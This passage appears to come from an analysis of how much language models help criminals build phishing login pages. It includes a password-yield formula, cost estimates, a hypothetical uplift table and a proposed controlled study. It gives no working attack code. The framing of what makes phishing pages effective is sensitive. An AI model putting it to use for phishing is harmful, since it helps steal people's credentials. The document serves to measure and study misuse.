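**stolen passwords = emails delivered × share who click × share who type a password × share the page records**

The email mostly determines the click rate, while the code affects how many visitors enter a password and how many of those passwords the page records. Suppose 1,000 emails arrive and 54% of the recipients click, giving 540 visitors. On a good page, 20% of them enter a password and the page records 95% of those, so the phisher gets about 103. On a poor page, 10% enter a password and a fault loses half of those, so the phisher gets 27. The good page collects almost four times as many passwords from the same number of visitors.

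Code also affects what a campaign costs to set up. Heiding and colleagues estimated that building their automated email system took 260 hours, worth about $16,120. If clicks led to money at a middling rate, a phisher would have to target 9,878 people to cover that cost. A coding model that halved the hours would reduce that number to about 4,900. However, the researchers borrowed their rate from ordinary online sales, and the original figure varies from 2,832 to 45,860 people across the range of rates they considered.

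Few phishers would pay the full cost in any case, because they can rent a ready-made service such as Outsider.

### How to measure the uplift for phishing code

The choice of alternative largely explains the dispute over uplift. Suppose researchers gave volunteers a day to build a working imitation of an invented company's login page, and got these results:

| Volunteers | Web search only | Ready-made kit | Language model |
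|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 10% succeed | 70% succeed | 60% succeed |
| Programmers | 80% succeed | 90% succeed | 95% succeed |

For beginners, the model raises the success rate by 50 percentage points compared with a web search, but it does 10 points worse than the kit. A researcher studying model capabilities might report the 50-point gain, while forum members who already have kits would see no reason to switch. For programmers, the success rate hardly changes, and the main benefit might be finishing in one hour instead of six.

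A useful study would therefore record time and cost as well as success. It would also need a group with both the kit and the model, because real offenders can combine them. They might take the structure from an old kit and use the model to change the brand and fix faults. The researchers should count refusals separately from failed code. Testers who don't know which group made each page should check whether it works. The study could be done safely on a closed network with made-up passwords.

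The study would need about 97 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 40% to 60%. With four groups of beginners and four of programmers, that is nearly 780 people.

Volunteers, though, may give up sooner than criminals, and they have no accomplices to ask for help. Anthropic and other providers could supply part of the missing evidence by publishing results from a random sample of the accounts they ban for phishing, including those with short histories. Police who seize a phishing group's computers could compare how long its members took to build pages before and after they started using a model. Both sources would be incomplete, but they would measure phishing code directly, which none of the existing figures do.
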